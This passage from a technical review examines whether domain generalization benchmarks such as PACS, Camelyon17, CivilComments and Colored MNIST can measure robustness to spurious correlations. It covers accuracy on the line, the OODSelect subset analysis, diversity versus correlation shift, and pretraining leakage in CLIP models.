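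The data also included exceptions to the pattern. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, among models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50% to 95%. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern (R² = 0.44), but using noise with the same covariance as the images mostly restored it (R² = 0.93).

### The misspecification argument

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks with this regularity can't measure robustness to a harmful shift. If spurious features hurt accuracy in the test domain, models that rely on them more should do better in training and worse in the test. If the two accuracies rise together instead, the benchmark apparently lacks a harmful shift.

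The two-feature example shows the mechanism. The table compares three classifiers that all give the invariant feature a weight of 1 but give the spurious feature different weights.

| Weight on the spurious feature | Training domain | Test, weakened to t = 0.7 | Test, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 88.5 | 50.0 |

With the weakened shortcut, test accuracy rises with training accuracy and then levels off. With the reversed one, it falls steadily.

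Salaudeen and colleagues work out exactly which shifts will expose a model that depends on spurious features, and report that accuracy on the line disappears under such shifts. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line. They list the few that don't, and suggest looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt old correlations. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and the team also found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments.

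A strong correlation is weaker evidence than a perfect line because real networks differ in overall quality as well as in how much they use spurious features. Suppose a poor network extracts an invariant feature with mean y and a good one extracts it with mean 2y. Both also extract a spurious feature with mean y in training and mean zero in the test domain.

| Network and classifier | Training domain | Test domain |
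|---|---|---|
| Poor network, ERM | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| Poor network, invariant | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Good network, ERM | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Good network, invariant | 97.7 | 97.7 |

Removing the spurious feature helps both networks, yet the correlation between the two accuracies over these four models, after applying Φ⁻¹, is 0.83. A benchmark can therefore show a strong positive correlation and still reward invariance. Ruling this out would require comparing models of equal quality that differ in how much they use the shortcut, and for most photographs nobody knows what the shortcut is.

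A benchmark without accuracy on the line (a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy) is a better candidate for testing invariance, but the lack of that correlation doesn't prove that a shortcut has reversed. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

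### Failures hidden inside the average

The linear relation between accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in a test domain may hold for the whole test domain but fail for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025) searched for such parts with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. They then used an optimizer to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with accuracy in the training domains. They checked each subset on models they had not used in the search.

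The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset and test domain | Test examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, new demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
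| TerraIncognita, location L46 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On TerraIncognita, the correlation was 0.89 over all images from L46 but −0.77 over a selected 1,000. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training data, with centred animals in daylight. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The results for the selected subsets also held when the models used to find them and the models used to check them came from different architecture families, although the correlations changed in strength.

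By this measure, PACS is poorly suited to showing the benefits of invariance, at least with sketches as the test domain. LabelMe leaves far more room for those benefits, but DARE, IRM and GroupDRO all scored below ERM there. Evidently, the available invariance methods won't necessarily beat ERM even on a subset where better models do worse.

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern in these subsets, since a more accurate model is more likely to predict the true class of a mislabelled image and so be marked wrong. The team argues that it has not simply found hard or noisy examples, because accuracy on the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero. But that comparison doesn't rule out mislabelled images in the selected set.

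A correlation also shows the direction of an effect but not its size. On the X-rays, a more accurate model might lose one point on the selected 77% and gain ten on the rest, for a net gain of 1.5 points. The less accurate model would then be the worse choice for most purposes, unless errors on the selected patients mattered much more.

### New kinds of image and changed correlations

Before this dispute, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) had offered a different explanation in *OoD-Bench*. They argued that specialized methods rarely beat ERM because benchmarks mix two kinds of shift that call for different methods. In a diversity shift, some feature values occur only in the training data or only in the test data. In a correlation shift, the same values occur in both, but their relation to the label changes.

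Let z be the features that don't cause the label, with density p(z) in training and q(z) in the test. Let S be the values of z found in only one of the two and T the values found in both. The two measures, each between 0 and 1, are

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

To estimate them, the team trains a network to distinguish training examples from test examples using each image and its label, then compares the densities of the network's features.

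If digits come in two equally common colours, and each colour goes with its usual label in 90% of training images but 10% of test images, D_cor is 0.8. If the share falls only to 70%, D_cor is 0.2, although colour still predicts most of the test labels. A familiar shortcut becomes harmful only if the correlation shifts, but a shift doesn't always make it harmful, because D_cor is also positive when the correlation weakens without reversing.

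By their estimates, diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17, while correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA, and NICO, which contains images of animals and vehicles in varied settings. ImageNet-V2 has a noticeable correlation shift even though it looks almost identical to ImageNet.

The team compared ERM with 15 other algorithms, using a ResNet-18 except on Colored MNIST. Each algorithm gained a point for every dataset where it scored above ERM's margin of error and lost a point for every dataset where it scored below that margin. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these algorithms. VREx penalizes differences in loss between environments, and RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most during training.

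| Dataset or score | ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO | CORAL | MMD | RSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| OfficeHome | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 42.6 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 43.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| **Score, diversity shift** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
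| Colored MNIST | 29.9 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 50.7 | 28.6 |
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| NICO | 72.1 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 74.3 |
| **Score, correlation shift** | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

No algorithm beat ERM on both kinds of shift. Ye and colleagues take this as support for testing on both. That advice is reasonable, but their scoring rule exaggerates the difference between the two rankings. ERM's margin of error on PACS rounds to zero, so CORAL's lead of 0.1 points counts as a win. MMD gets +2 on the diversity datasets even though its average there is below ERM's.

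On the correlation datasets, VREx and GroupDRO lead only because of Colored MNIST, where GroupDRO's 32.5% is worse than guessing between the two classes. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's average is slightly below ERM's. The team also tuned on the test domain for Colored MNIST and CelebA. The results therefore show that some invariance methods can handle an artificially reversed correlation when tuned on it, but they give little sign of a benefit on photographs.

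*NICO++* (2023) instead presents its dataset as a superior benchmark because it has the highest covariate shift (change in the inputs) and the lowest concept shift (change in the relation between inputs and labels) of the datasets it compares. This makes it suitable for testing whether a classifier recognizes familiar objects in new settings, but less obviously suitable for testing whether a classifier ignores a feature whose relation to the label has changed.

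### Benchmarks with a reversed shortcut

Colour mostly agrees with the label in two of Colored MNIST's three domains and mostly disagrees in the third. The usual score averages accuracy over all three, which partly hides poor accuracy in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that baseline algorithms do well when tested on either of the first two domains and poorly on the third. A classifier that follows colour would get about 10% right in the third domain, so a DomainBed average of 52% is consistent with about 73% in each of the other two.

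The TCRI experiments also added a fourth domain. The reversed domain remained far behind the others when colour agreed with the label in the added domain too, but the gap narrowed a great deal when colour disagreed with the label there. The improvement came from training on a domain that showed the reversal, not just from having more domains.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) combines three text datasets with three ways of creating a shortcut and inverts the shortcut in the test data. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. This pattern matches the theory. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, by contrast, IRM scored below ERM. Because the inverted shortcuts are constructed, the experiment shows that IRM can work when its target problem is present, but it doesn't measure how often that problem arises.

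Methods can also improve greatly on ERM on the usual photographs when they have some information about the test domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports improvements of 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA with a small amount of unlabelled test-domain data. Most competing adaptation methods had limited success on the same benchmarks, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes this partly to methods that align the domains' overall feature distributions, which can align backgrounds instead of birds.

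### Causal features in tables

Researchers can try to identify the causal features in a table of named variables, which is hard to do with photographs. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) for 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Predictors that used all the available features were more accurate than those restricted to causal ones, in both the original and new domains. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to a new domain.

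This result is expected if the correlation between non-causal features and the label usually weakens under shift without reversing. It could also mean that the tables omit important causes and the other variables partly act as proxies for them. Either way, the result is evidence against using only causal features on this kind of data, but it doesn't show what would happen under a shift chosen to break the non-causal features' correlation with the label.

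### Pretraining on the test domain

A domain missing from the fine-tuning data may still be common in the pretraining data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalization doesn't address pretrained weights, which can leak information about the supposedly unseen domain. The problem grew with models such as CLIP, whose web-scale training data include drawings, paintings and cartoons as well as photographs.

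*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) measures how much this exposure matters. The researchers sorted images from LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, into clean subsets of natural images and of renditions such as drawings. They trained CLIP models on different mixtures and amounts of each. Models trained on just one of the two domains generalized to the other only about as well as models trained on ImageNet. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness therefore came from training on images from the test domain, and a larger dataset from a single domain did not make up for lacking them.

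For this reason, the near-perfect PACS score of a simple classifier on the large CLIP model's features is weak evidence that the classifier can extrapolate from three domains to a fourth. Comparing classifiers on the same features is still fair, but it can't show how much an invariance method would help on a domain missing from both the training data and pretraining.

In the Gaussian account of accuracy on the line, pretraining can lift a model above the line because the extra data may contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues found that this depends on the task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, fine-tuned ImageNet models fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they fell on a different one. They conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles helped more with wildlife camera images than with images taken from overhead.

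The OODSelect study also tested vision-language models without fine-tuning. Their accuracy on the selected subsets correlated positively with their accuracy on the original training domains, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of robustness. Neither set of images comes from these models' training distribution, unless their web data included these public datasets, in which case both do.

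### Are mild shifts the right test?

One defence of the standard benchmarks is that they resemble the shifts users face. People ordinarily use classifiers on satellite images from later years and photographs from new wildlife cameras. If the model that is most accurate on the training domains is usually also the most accurate on the shifted data, practitioners can reasonably focus on ordinary accuracy. On this view, a correlation that still holds across the test data as a whole isn't spurious, and a benchmark that reverses the correlation between colour and label is artificial.

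The defence works when the goal is overall accuracy in a similar population, but some applications have a different goal. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model for detecting a collapsed lung that had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Tubes may be just as common in images from another hospital, so a test there would not reveal the problem. But the model would be most useful for patients who haven't been treated yet, and they have no tube.

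Suppose that 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs in a test set have already been treated with a chest tube. A model that detects 95% of the cases with tubes and 50% of those without detects 86% overall. A model that ignores tubes and detects 80% of both groups scores six points lower, although it is much better for untreated patients. The ranking would stay the same at a new hospital with the same share of tubes, but it would reverse on a test restricted to patients without them.
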